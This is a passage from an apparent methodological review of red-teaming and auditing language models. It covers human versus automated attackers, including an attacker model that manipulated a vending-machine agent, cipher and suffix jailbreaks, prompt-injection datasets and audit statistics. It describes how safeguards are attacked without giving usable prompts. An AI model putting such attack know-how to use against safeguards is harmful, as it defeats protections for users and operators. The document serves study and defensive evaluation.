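These averages can't be used to rank the attacks, because several combinations of attack and model are missing and each average covers a different set of models. Llama 2 is the only model with all four results. GCG succeeded against it 9% of the time and the human-written prompts 1.5%, but Downey-Webb and colleagues had optimised GCG against Llama 2, while the human prompts came from online communities whose members never saw how Llama 2 responded. The paper also lists GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 as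 0.5% in one table and 15.5% in another. The judge, GPT-4, matched human verdicts on only 67.5% of the human-written cases the researchers checked, which is too inaccurate to separate rates a point or two apart. In effect, the study compared a program with an archive of old human attacks, so it provides little evidence about people attacking a model live.

#### Equal budgets

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) tested people and the language model Llama 3.3 against a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive. Both got the same instructions and up to ten attempts to reword a story so that the classifier changed its verdict, without changing what the story said. They saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. The analysis covers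 223 people and 278 runs of Llama 3.3.

| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a true story look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a deceptive story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

The classifier labeled all the stories correctly at the start. Across both goals, its accuracy fell to 48% after the human attacks and 46% after the model's, so the overall attack success rates were about 52% and 54%. The model missed nearly every attack of one kind, but a tester who compared only those totals would conclude that it could replace the human attackers.

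Pfründer and colleagues also tested how much of the model's success came from rewriting alone. When they asked Llama to paraphrase the deceptive stories, with no mention of fooling anyone, 35.4% passed as true. With the adversarial instructions, 53.8% passed on the first attempt, so a good part of the effect came from paraphrasing alone.

The finding that people and the model did equally well has limits. The people were online workers paid £9 an hour, with no prize to compete for, and half of them finished within 26 minutes. Skilled attackers with more at stake might have done better than 52%. The model, Llama 3.3, was the most effective of three that Pfründer and colleagues had tried. They also excluded the 70 human rewrites that raters judged least faithful to the original, and 52 model runs that had shortened a story too much.

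This study concerns one deception classifier, and no language model had to resist an instruction. The most similar systems in red teaming are the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, which are mostly small text classifiers. A filter's dangerous error is to pass hostile text as harmless, which resembles the deception classifier's error of accepting a deceptive story as true. If the resemblance holds, automated attackers may be better suited to testing filters than their overall average suggests, but nobody has tested this.

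#### An attacker trained at scale

The best result for a program so far comes from GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues built it by training GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of models that were learning to resist at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as the corresponding stage for one of OpenAI's recent flagship models.

They then took scenarios from a public prompt-injection challenge held in 2025, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without seeing the target's responses. It did better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the human attackers.

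The models' advantage came partly from greater access to the target. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before submitting one, and during training it often saw the probabilities that the target assigned to each word, which an outside attacker rarely gets. It trained with earlier OpenAI models, perhaps including GPT-5.1 itself. The fairest comparison may therefore be between the people and GPT-5.5 without query access, which ended in a draw. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people might find kinds of attack that it would never try.

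Even with those reservations, this is a marked change from October 2025, when the automated search did worse than the crowd. GPT-Red also succeeded outside a benchmark. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that an attacker can prepare in a simulation and then succeed against the working system.

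Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then replayed its attacks on the models they hadn't been written for. The attacks didn't always transfer, because GPT-Red had learned to look for each target's own weaknesses. A benchmark that replays attacks that succeeded on one model will therefore tend to make the next model look safer than it is.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the tests of that model show how much depends on the attacker:

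| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 challenge | 0%, after correcting one scoring error |
| GPT-Red, with access to the model, in scenarios from the same challenge | Under 4% |
| Attacks and scenarios held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |

The fixed human attacks no longer reveal any weakness, though people who could develop attacks against GPT-5.6 itself might still find one. More surprisingly, an adaptive attacker did worse than some fixed attacks, but the scenarios differ, and the held-out attacks included the stronger half of a collection GPT-Red had already produced. Adapting helps an attacker, but a fixed list can still be hard if its attacks are chosen for their strength.

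The figure of under 4% also calls for caution because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which gave it an advantage like the one Khan and Akhil P's filter had against familiar attacks. A drop in GPT-Red's success is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red. Measuring how the model would do against other attackers requires one that had no part in its training, whether a person or a program from another laboratory.

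## Who writes the attacks

Attackers from outside a laboratory can still resemble one another, so a benchmark of "diverse human-written attacks" may be less varied than it sounds. "Diverse" could mean that the attackers differ in language, background or expertise, or that the attacks differ in their goals, methods or wording. A set of attacks can vary widely in one of these respects but little in the others.

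Suppose a hundred people in 20 countries each write ten messages, in their own language, to get a chatbot to reveal a password by posing as its owner. The people and the wording vary widely, but all thousand messages have the same goal and method. A model that learned to distrust anyone claiming to be its owner would resist nearly all of them.

### Many goals, few methods

Published sets have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public set of suffix attacks, which add an optimised string to the end of a request. The prompts all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string. The paper's replacement set has 850 different requests, all with the same attack construction. This suited its purpose of checking whether a jailbreak detector works across requests, but the set would be a poor sample of attack methods.

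The data set in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) contains 69,454 harmful requests from 13 public sources, but only 261 wrappers, the texts that surround a request to make a model comply. Putting every request in every wrapper would produce 18 million prompts but no new goals or methods. The set is also a poor record of how people write attacks, because about 70% of the requests come from WildJailbreak, which *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes as synthetic. To make WildJailbreak, a program extracted jailbreak tactics from real conversations and combined them into new prompts, so the prompts probably don't reflect how often people use each tactic.

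Methods are harder to count than requests because researchers disagree about what makes two attacks different. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) propose classifying an attack by the part of the text that sways the model. An attacker can alter the instruction itself, its apparent source, its readability, the reason given for obeying, the situation the model is supposedly in, or the required form of the answer. The scheme leaves out the attacker's goal and the channel that carries the text, since both can change while the method stays the same.

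Damianakis and Psounis applied the scheme to 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and found that 77% used only one or two of the six kinds of manipulation. They also classified 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant behind live defences. The competitors favoured kinds of manipulation that were relatively rare in the benchmarks. A language model assigned the labels, which closely matched the first author's on a sample of 300. This shows that the model applied the scheme consistently, though another group might have drawn the categories differently.

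Sets of multi-turn attacks have similar gaps. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), one existing set consists mostly of attacks that give the model a persona, and every conversation in another has exactly five turns.

### How practitioners build prompt sets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-team data sets. All had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part, so the interviews are better evidence about universities than about companies.

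Some of the practitioners adapted existing data sets, some wrote new ones (sometimes with a language model's help), and four collected conversations between people and models. Reusing a well-known set made it easier to compare results with earlier papers, but it meant accepting someone else's definition of harm. Few practitioners questioned those definitions, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

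Writing a set from scratch also involves such choices. A practitioner who built a set about social stigmas consulted people and earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. That scope is defensible for an American product, but a user elsewhere could easily mistake the set for a general test.

Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message. Such attacks may miss much of a model's vulnerability, since Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. None of the 22 had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming, although one pointed out that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

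Eight practitioners had people evaluate some of the answers. Practitioners generally trusted human judgement more than a model's, and some had more specific reasons for using people. One hired online workers to check whether an automatic classifier's verdicts were reliable enough to use. Another read samples to understand what the model was doing, then adjusted the attack algorithm. Most had no particular criteria for choosing raters. Those who relied on automatic judges usually gave scale as the reason, and one had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions.

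Providers' rules also affect what researchers can test. OpenAI flagged one participant's lab for violating its terms of use, because the lab's research required generating and evaluating harmful content, and the lab lost access to the company's models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports that its researchers asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply and left those models out. Researchers who want to keep their accounts have reason to choose milder requests or models they can download, and either choice changes what the published attacks represent.

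### Instructions to attackers

An organiser's instructions can narrow the range of attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examined 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. It identified 13 ways they differed, including the length of the instructions, the time allowed, the rewards and the definition of harm. Some organisers simply asked people to make the model behave badly, while others supplied a detailed list of harms. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Some published reports don't describe the instructions at all.

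The paper then tested some of these differences in an experiment. Its researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human attackers, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. The least detailed version named only the area, the next named a type of harm within it, and the most detailed added one specific harm.

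A single model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each of 45 sets of instructions and revised them with an automated method. The researchers ran the attacks on five models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts produced a usable response.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Names an area / a type of harm / a specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
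| Without / with worked examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The differences are modest but large enough to affect comparisons between models. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds by 1.31. Two organisers who tested the same model on different areas of harm could therefore report a gap nearly as large as the typical gap between two models.

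The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The versions of each organisation's instructions either all had worked examples or all lacked them, so the comparison is between five documents that also differed in many other ways. The researchers assigned the level of detail themselves, so its effect is more trustworthy, but it was small and varied between models. On GLM-5.2, for example, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm and about 5% when the instructions were more detailed.

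A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean the instructions were better. An attacker with broad instructions can choose a mild goal that the model is more willing to help with, and the judge counted mild and severe harms alike. An organiser who wanted to know about one severe harm would learn more from the detailed instructions, even with fewer successes.

Like many of the tests it examines, the experiment is a simulation, with a language model in place of human attackers. The main patterns were the same when a stronger model played the attacker. But a person might get bored, or misread or ignore a long document, and the paper warns that simulations can't replace research with people.

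### Where human attacks come from

Human attacks usually come from one of four sources, each with its own selection bias.

| Source | Who contributes | What the source probably over-represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize competitions | People with the time and skill to compete | Attacks that the rules reward, and near-copies of them |
| Paid work | Crowdworkers or hired experts | Harms that attackers can produce in the time allowed |
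| Online forums | People who enjoy sharing what they find | Attacks that worked and that nobody minded making public |
| Real misuse | People who want the harmful output | Attacks that someone has managed to detect |

Competition organisers choose the goals, so the submissions show what people do to score points. Damianakis and Psounis kept LLMail-Inject separate from the benchmarks when counting methods, because its near-duplicates would have dominated the count. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition succeeded. A dataset of all submissions therefore consists mostly of failed attacks, and keeping only the successful ones biases it towards attacks that worked on the particular systems tested.

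Rewards also influence the attacks that experts write. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers working for a bounty programme or a government institute, and 19 of the 28 rely on ciphers. A cipher can hide a request from a filter that expects ordinary text. The high share of ciphers may therefore reflect the safeguards these attackers faced, or the researchers' selection, more than the habits of attackers in general.

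In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and sometimes left harder areas untested. Experts usually had fewer limits on their time, and they chose different risks and explored them in more detail. If a crowdworked set contains few attacks on a difficult subject, the reason may be the time limit rather than the model's strength.

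Jailbreaks collected from forums are the ones somebody chose to share. Criminals with a reliable method have good reason to keep it to themselves, and few people post their failures. Researchers then filter the posts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* kept jailbreak texts of 200 to 4,000 characters and removed any that broke a rule on severe content. Its dataset would therefore lack very short attacks and the most extreme ones, even if forum users had posted them.

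Records of real misuse come closest to the attacks a benchmark is supposed to represent, but someone has to find them among millions of ordinary conversations. One practitioner in the interview study used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts, then kept those whose answers Llama Guard marked as harmful. This saves a lot of reading, but the sample omits any attack that either tool misses.

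Collecting attacks with a filter can misrepresent how common each kind is. Suppose that real traffic contains 1,000 blunt attacks and 1,000 disguised ones, and that a filter catches 90% of the blunt attacks and 30% of the disguised ones. The caught attacks would be 900 blunt and 300 disguised, so 75% of the set would be blunt, compared with 50% of the real attacks. Collecting ten times as much traffic would give the same 75%.

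In July 2026, Kaur could not find a large public sample of real attack traffic, and one still doesn't seem to exist. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public data sets of prompt injections into 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but these come from benchmarks and competitions, and English is over-represented. They report that the largest collections are still private, including more than 40 million submissions to Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Even if the company behind Gandalf released those submissions, they would show how people play a game rather than how they carry out real attacks.

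Some real prompt injection attacks are visible on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. A similar scan isn't possible for jailbreaks, because people type them into private conversations.

### A very large collection

A large collection of attack prompts may not represent real traffic. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, released JailbreakDB, which has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. The team gathered them while reviewing 272 papers, so an attack's chance of inclusion depended on whether a researcher had collected or generated it.

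The number of sources limits what the collection can show about attacks from other sources. If the 48 sources were equally large, each would supply about 9,290 prompts. Suppose the correlation in success between two prompts from the same source is 0.1. The design effect is then about 930, and the effective sample size for predicting success on a new source is about 480. As with variants of a seed, adding more prompts from the same sources couldn't raise it above 480.

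Adding sources would raise that limit without removing the bias. If researchers never see the methods that criminals keep private, another 48 sources of published prompts will lack those methods too.

JailbreakDB is still useful for looking up known attacks, training a filter or tracing where a prompt came from. But for their own main experiment, Hong and colleagues instead chose 100 requests from three benchmarks. Half were requests that models often answered without any attack, which would be hard for the defences, and half were requests that models usually refused, which would be hard for the attacks. A small sample chosen for a stated purpose suited their question better than the huge collection they had gathered from whatever was available.

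### Effects of language and authorship

People from different backgrounds presumably find different failures, but evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about asking a model whether long phone use harms the eyes. The model gave a harsh, sarcastic warning in English, but in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A team that worked only in English would have missed the second failure.

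The evidence for dialect is better. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues that compared prompts in African-American English and Standard American English. The models associated speakers of African-American English with more negative stereotypes, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements. The experiment varied the text, not the attackers, but a red team in which nobody uses the dialect is unlikely to write such prompts.

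Translating an English list doesn't fully solve this. A practitioner in South Korea pointed out that a reply can sound natural in English and strange in Korean, so a test in many languages can still reflect only one culture. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, tests culturally grounded requests both unchanged and under an automated attack. This separates the effect of the attack from that of the language and setting. Separating the effect of language from that of culture would require testing the same local request in two languages.

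In the clearest measurement of how an attack's author affects its success, Hong and colleagues ran one jailbreak method against Qwen3-8B on 100 requests and changed only the model that helped write the attack. The success rate was 27% when Qwen3-8B helped attack itself, 42% with GPT-5.2, 44% with GPT-4o mini and 61% with Vicuna-13B, an older model with little training to refuse. At least one of the four succeeded on 88% of the requests.

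GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini had almost the same success rate, but both succeeded on only 18 of the 100 requests, about as many as expected by chance (0.42 × 0.44 × 100 = 18.5). Two testers, each using one of these assistants, would have found the target model about equally vulnerable, but mostly through different requests. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

The two GPT models also refused to help write 12% to 14% of the attacks, and these refusals counted as failures. Human attackers may also avoid subjects they find disturbing. If a report lists only successes and failures, readers can't tell that nobody tried those subjects.

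### Exposure and publication

Writing and reading attacks can distress people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used a model as the attacker to avoid exposing paid participants. The researchers still had to read some of the output, including narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm, and the paper warns that people who review automated attacks face much the same exposure as people who write them.

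Protecting attackers from harm can conflict with recruiting varied attackers. Members of a group targeted by hate speech may be better at noticing abuse in a model's answers, but the work would expose them to abuse about themselves. An organiser who spares them by recruiting only people outside the group may miss that abuse.

Publishing the attacks carries a different risk, because a working attack can also help an offender. Hong and colleagues publicly released JailbreakDB. The researchers in the framing experiment offered their raw attacks and answers only on request, to other researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. They also cut off their published examples before any usable instructions.

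*AgentDrift* (2026) publishes thousands of instructions for making an agent leak data, delete files or move money, but it uses only fictitious targets and withholds the prompts and scripts that generated the attacks. The paper argues that a labelled corpus helps people who build detectors more than it helps attackers, because the attack patterns are already in public literature. Fictitious targets make publication safer, but an invented company or address might also help a model recognise a test.

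## How a thorough audit would be designed

A thorough audit combines several tests, each supporting a different claim. Suppose the company with the log assistant wants to let it work unsupervised at night. A fixed list of prompts would show whether old attacks still fail, and an adaptive attacker would show how hard it is to find new ones, but neither test alone would be enough to make the decision.

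| Step | Claim that a good result supports |
| --- | --- |
| 1. State the claim and the threat model | Nothing about the model yet, but later results become tests of a fixed claim |
| 2. Run a mock | The test software counts and reports correctly |
| 3. Run a fixed prompt set on the live model | This version handles these prompts no worse than the last one did |
| 4. Run automated adaptive attacks | This program, with this budget, rarely succeeds against this version |
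| 5. Run human attackers on the deployed system | People like these, with this much time and access, rarely get past the whole product |
| 6. Hold back attack families and prompts | The defences work on attacks their builders hadn't seen |
| 7. Check the judge against human labels | The reported rates are close to what careful people would report |
| 8. Run positive controls | These attackers can find a weakness of a known size |
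| 9. Repeat after each model update | The claims still hold for the current version |

The steps don't strictly follow their numbered order. The tester has to set aside the held-out attacks before anyone tunes a defence, and runs the controls at the same time as the attacks on the target.

### Fixing the claim in advance

A threat model describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and means. Wang and colleagues list questions to answer when writing one, including whether the attacker is the user or an outsider, what they want and why, whether they know which model they are attacking, and whether they can query it repeatedly. The log assistant's attacker is an outsider who can write to the logs, wants an intrusion left out of the summary, and never sees the summary. If the auditors show summaries to their attackers, the audit tests a stronger attacker than the auditors expect. This is a reasonable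 safety margin, but the report should mention it.

A testable claim might be that fewer than 5% of one-day attack campaigns hide an intrusion. The number of independent campaigns, all unsuccessful, needed for a 95% upper bound is:

| Claimed success rate per campaign | Campaigns needed |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 2% | 149 |
| Below 1% | 299 |

Kaur wants testers to register the harm categories, the smallest rate they aim to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule before the release decision. The plan should also cover what happens if an attack works. One success in 59 campaigns raises the upper bound on the success rate to 7.8%, so the company can't claim that the rate is below 5%. If the company fixes the vulnerability and reruns only the successful attack, it has tested only the fix. It needs to run 59 new campaigns to test the 5% claim again.

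### The mock and the fixed list

The mock is for testing the code, as Pandey and Bhujang recommend for theirs, but it can also test the statistics. Suppose its author simulates 30 attackers with 20 prompts each, makes each attacker's prompts succeed or fail together, and sets the true success rate at 2%. A correct 95% upper bound should fall below 2% in at most 5% of runs. An analysis that treats the 600 prompts as independent will give a bound of 0.5% in about 55% of runs, and the team can find this mistake before paying any attackers.

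For the fixed list, the tester sends the same prompts to the old and new versions with the same settings and the same judge. Only prompts whose verdict changes help show which version is safer. Random variation alone should produce about as many changes for the better as for the worse, so 12 new failures against 3 new refusals would be a warning. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 4% of the time.

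A comparison between models only works if nothing but the model changes. In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between releases.

Results on direct requests also poorly predict where attacks will work. In version 1.0, models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of direct requests about violent crime (3 of 192), the lowest rate of the 11 categories. Under attack, that rate rose to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category. The rate for sexual content was the highest on direct requests, at 20.31%, and fell to 17.67% under attack. Maple and colleagues reason that an attack has the most refusals to overturn where models refuse most. An auditor who assigned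 human attackers only to categories with bad scores on direct requests would have skipped violent crime.

### Attackers who adapt

For an adaptive attack, a whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur defines an independent repetition as one that starts from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. A program that carries its best prompts from one run into the next is therefore running a single campaign.

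A few failed attack campaigns can be stronger evidence of safety than hundreds of prompts that drew no harmful response, but only if such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models and rarely against acceptable ones. The audit needs controls to check this.

Human attackers should face the deployed system, with its filters, monitoring and staff. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing each safeguard separately, because a strong one can hide the weakness of another. But only a test of the safeguards together shows whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose the log assistant's filter stops 90% of attacks and the model resists 90%. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through, but if they fail on the same attacks, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing.

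They also suggest having some testers act as ordinary office workers and others as intruders who have logged in to the workspace. The ordinary workers' sessions show how often the defences block legitimate work. For chatbots, Wang and colleagues prioritise multi-turn attacks over single-message ones, because models trained to resist single messages have remained vulnerable to attacks spread across a conversation.

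The attackers should come from several pools, such as security specialists, bounty hunters and people who use the product at work, since each pool has its own biases. If 20 campaigns from each of three pools all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 4.9% for the whole group but 13.9% for each pool. The 4.9% applies to an equal mix of the three pools, which the auditor chose and which may not resemble the mix of real attackers. If the specialists' true success rate were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 of their campaigns would fail. An auditor who is mainly worried about specialists should therefore spend most of the budget on them.

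### Held-out attacks, labels and controls

The auditor should hold back whole families of attack, not just individual prompts, because the developer may have trained on other prompts of the same kind. The held-out set becomes a little less independent each time the developer sees results on it and changes the system. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep such sets under controlled access.

Auditors also have to make sure that the target model isn't used to construct the attack. The MLCommons team missed that Qwen2.5-7B was used in both roles, partly because it appeared under two names. For the next release, the team plans to match models by checkpoint (the exact saved set of weights) instead of by name, and to draw the underlying requests from a private set instead of a public one.

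Checking the judge is easy to do badly. Maple and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 859 answers. It passed 16.4% of the answers that people had labelled violations and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. At that second error rate, a safe model would score 37.9% unsafe, yet the benchmark's overall rate was 18.65% even under attack. The judge must therefore have flagged safe answers less often on the benchmark than in the labelled sample, so these error rates can't be used to correct the published scores. The labelled answers came from 15 requests under ten attacks, and Maple and colleagues say that answers to attacks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests. One person labelled most of the sample, although nine people had agreed well on the final verdict for a first batch of 40.

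An auditor can avoid this mismatch by having people label a random sample of the answers collected in the audit itself, including ones the judge passed. The size of that sample limits how low a harm rate the auditor can claim. If the judge finds no harm in 10,000 answers and people find none in a random 300 of them, up to 1% of the answers could still be harmful. Running more prompts through the same judge wouldn't lower that figure.

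The same attackers should also work on a positive control, which is a model with a known weakness, for the same pay and without knowing which model they have. If their campaigns against the target fail, that is mainly evidence that the target is less weak than the control. The target could still have a smaller weakness, since a model that one campaign in 20 could break would survive 30 campaigns 21% of the time. A control with a slight weakness is therefore more informative than one that anybody can break.

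When there is no good estimate of how often the attack succeeds against an acceptable model, Kaur advises using an upper limit, which understates the evidence from a failed attack rather than overstating it.

These results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. A new model needs a full new audit. After a small change to a filter or the instructions, the company could rerun the fixed list and the automated attacks, then repeat the human campaigns only if either result gets worse. This saves money but is riskier, because a small change can introduce a vulnerability that only people would find.

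### A worked example

Suppose 30 people each write 20 prompts without seeing the model's replies, and none of the 600 prompts succeeds. In a different audit, the same 30 people each run one adaptive campaign, and none of the campaigns succeeds.

| How the auditor counts | Number of trials | 95% upper bound | What the bound describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 prompts, all independent | 600 | 0.5% | Success per prompt |
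| 600 prompts, with a correlation of 0.2 within each person | About 125 | About 2.4% (an approximation) | Success per prompt |
| 30 adaptive campaigns | 30 | 9.5% | Success per campaign |

The middle row accounts for the tendency of one person's prompts to resemble each other. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective sample size is 600/4.8 = 125. The 2.4% is only a rough figure because it comes from putting 125 into the formula for independent trials. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each person their own success rate. With the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 1.3%.

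Both figures depend on the assumed correlation of 0.2. If it were 0.5, the approximation would give 5.1% and the beta-binomial model 2.8%. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from the audit, because without any successes they can't see whether successes cluster. They could estimate it by having the same people attack the positive control, where some prompts should work.

The 9.5% in the last row is an upper bound on the chance that a person who can learn from each failure gets through. It describes a different quantity from the figures above it, so it does not mean the adaptive audit had the worst result. The fixed-prompt audit gives the same 9.5% bound for a person with 20 fixed prompts, since none of its 30 people succeeded either. The adaptive audit takes more time per person, but its statistics are no weaker and its attacker is more realistic.

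Having each person write more prompts would do little to lower the 9.5% upper bound. Recruiting more people would lower it, and it would take 59 to reach 5%. In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5-Mini, people broke the trained and monitored version in 7.1% of their assignments. If each campaign had the same chance of breaking a system, that system would still have an 11% chance of getting through all 30 without a failure. If one of the 30 campaigns succeeded, the upper bound would rise to about 15%.

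### Measuring the simulation gap

A team that wants to use a mock for more than debugging has to measure how differently the mock behaves from the live model. Pandey and Bhujang's comparison is a good example to follow. The protocol below adds a breakdown by attack type and a rule for when to stop using the mock.

1. Draw a random subset of cases within each combination of attack type, task and defence. Choosing the cases where the mock predicts success would hide the attacks it misses.
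2. Run the mock and the live model on that subset, with the same number of answers per case and the same definition of success.
3. For each attack type, report both success rates, the average absolute error across conditions, and the correlation.
4. For each defence, compare the improvement on the mock with the improvement on the live model.
5. Drop the mock for any attack type where its error exceeds a limit set before the live run.

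The acceptable error in the mock should depend on the decision it informs. If a company would switch defences for a 20-point improvement, two errors of 10 points in opposite directions could create or erase that improvement, so the mock's error has to stay below 10 points. Chance alone produces some error. With 100 independent live trials of an attack that works half the time, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way, and even a perfect mock would differ from the measured rate by 4 points on average. Showing that the error is below 10 points therefore usually takes several hundred trials of each attack type, or fewer when the live rate is near 0% or 100%.

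Pandey and Bhujang's mock would fail this test because its average error was at least 22 points on every task. But it was nearly exact for context manipulation against undefended summaries, so a team that tested only that condition would have wrongly kept it.

Correlations for individual attack types need careful interpretation. The experiment has only 12 conditions per type, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. For obfuscated payloads, the live rate was 0% in all 12 conditions, so a correlation can't be calculated and the average error is the only useful figure.

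If a mock passes, its results can be trusted only for similar cases on that version of the model. An update can change the live model's rates while the mock's stay the same, so auditors have to repeat the comparison after each update. The same protocol works for simulated environments, with test accounts on the real service in place of the live model.

### What the report should contain

Kaur offers a reporting template for tests that find no successful attack. Testers complete it for each harm category and each model before the result goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its 22 fields fall into a few groups:

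- **What the tester did:** the harm category with its threat model, the attack procedure and the trial unit.
- **Counts:** the exact number of trials and successes, the answers sampled per prompt, the correlation between related trials and the effective sample size.
- **Precision:** an exact upper bound that ignores the correlation, another that models it, the smallest difference the test aimed to detect, and its chance of detecting that difference.
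- **Strength of the evidence:** the attack's success rates on unsafe and acceptable models, the resulting likelihood ratio, and the ratio that the decision requires.
- **Reach:** how the test inputs differ from those in use, how consistent the results are across rewordings, and how held-out attack families perform.
- **Conclusion:** the strongest claim the test supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for a test of any practical size to rule out.

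If the harm may be too rare for the test to detect, Kaur wants the tester to state that a clean result can't certify safety and to name the other evidence the decision relies on.

Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. This is true of the counts but optimistic for some other fields. An auditor can't measure the distance to real attack traffic without a sample of that traffic, and estimating the success rate on an acceptable model takes a separate experiment. A partly completed template is still useful, because an empty field shows readers what the claim lacks.

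Current reports omit even the simple fields. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one reported outcome with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. Kaur leaves the full audit to separate work, so the review is better evidence that the gap is widespread than of its exact size.

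MLCommons publishes results only if they are precise enough. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by harm category because they couldn't calculate a sound margin of error. They had only 24 requests per category, and any margin they calculated wouldn't have accounted for the judge's mistakes.

### Official requirements

The closest official counterpart to this design is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Following the code is optional for developers who show compliance in another way.

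The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It commits signatories to using methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. It also treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle and calls for continuous assessment of safeguards, which matches the audit's final step.

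Appendix 3.2 is the part most relevant to attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring evaluators to match the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Its examples of suitable methods include extra computing time, tools and fine-tuning. On a fair reading, a fixed list of old prompts wouldn't meet this requirement for a model that skilled people will attack. However, the chapter applies to models, not AI systems, so it is a less direct basis for testing a finished product such as the log assistant.

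The code also provides for independent external evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions, one for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Similarity depends on benchmark results and features such as architecture. The second exemption in effect lets one model stand in for another, but benchmark scores can be weak evidence that two models are similarly safe. On AgentDojo, for example, systems with identical static scores differed widely under adaptive attack.

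Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. SB 315 became law in July 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*), and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state unique in requiring independent audits of large AI developers. Under the bill's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

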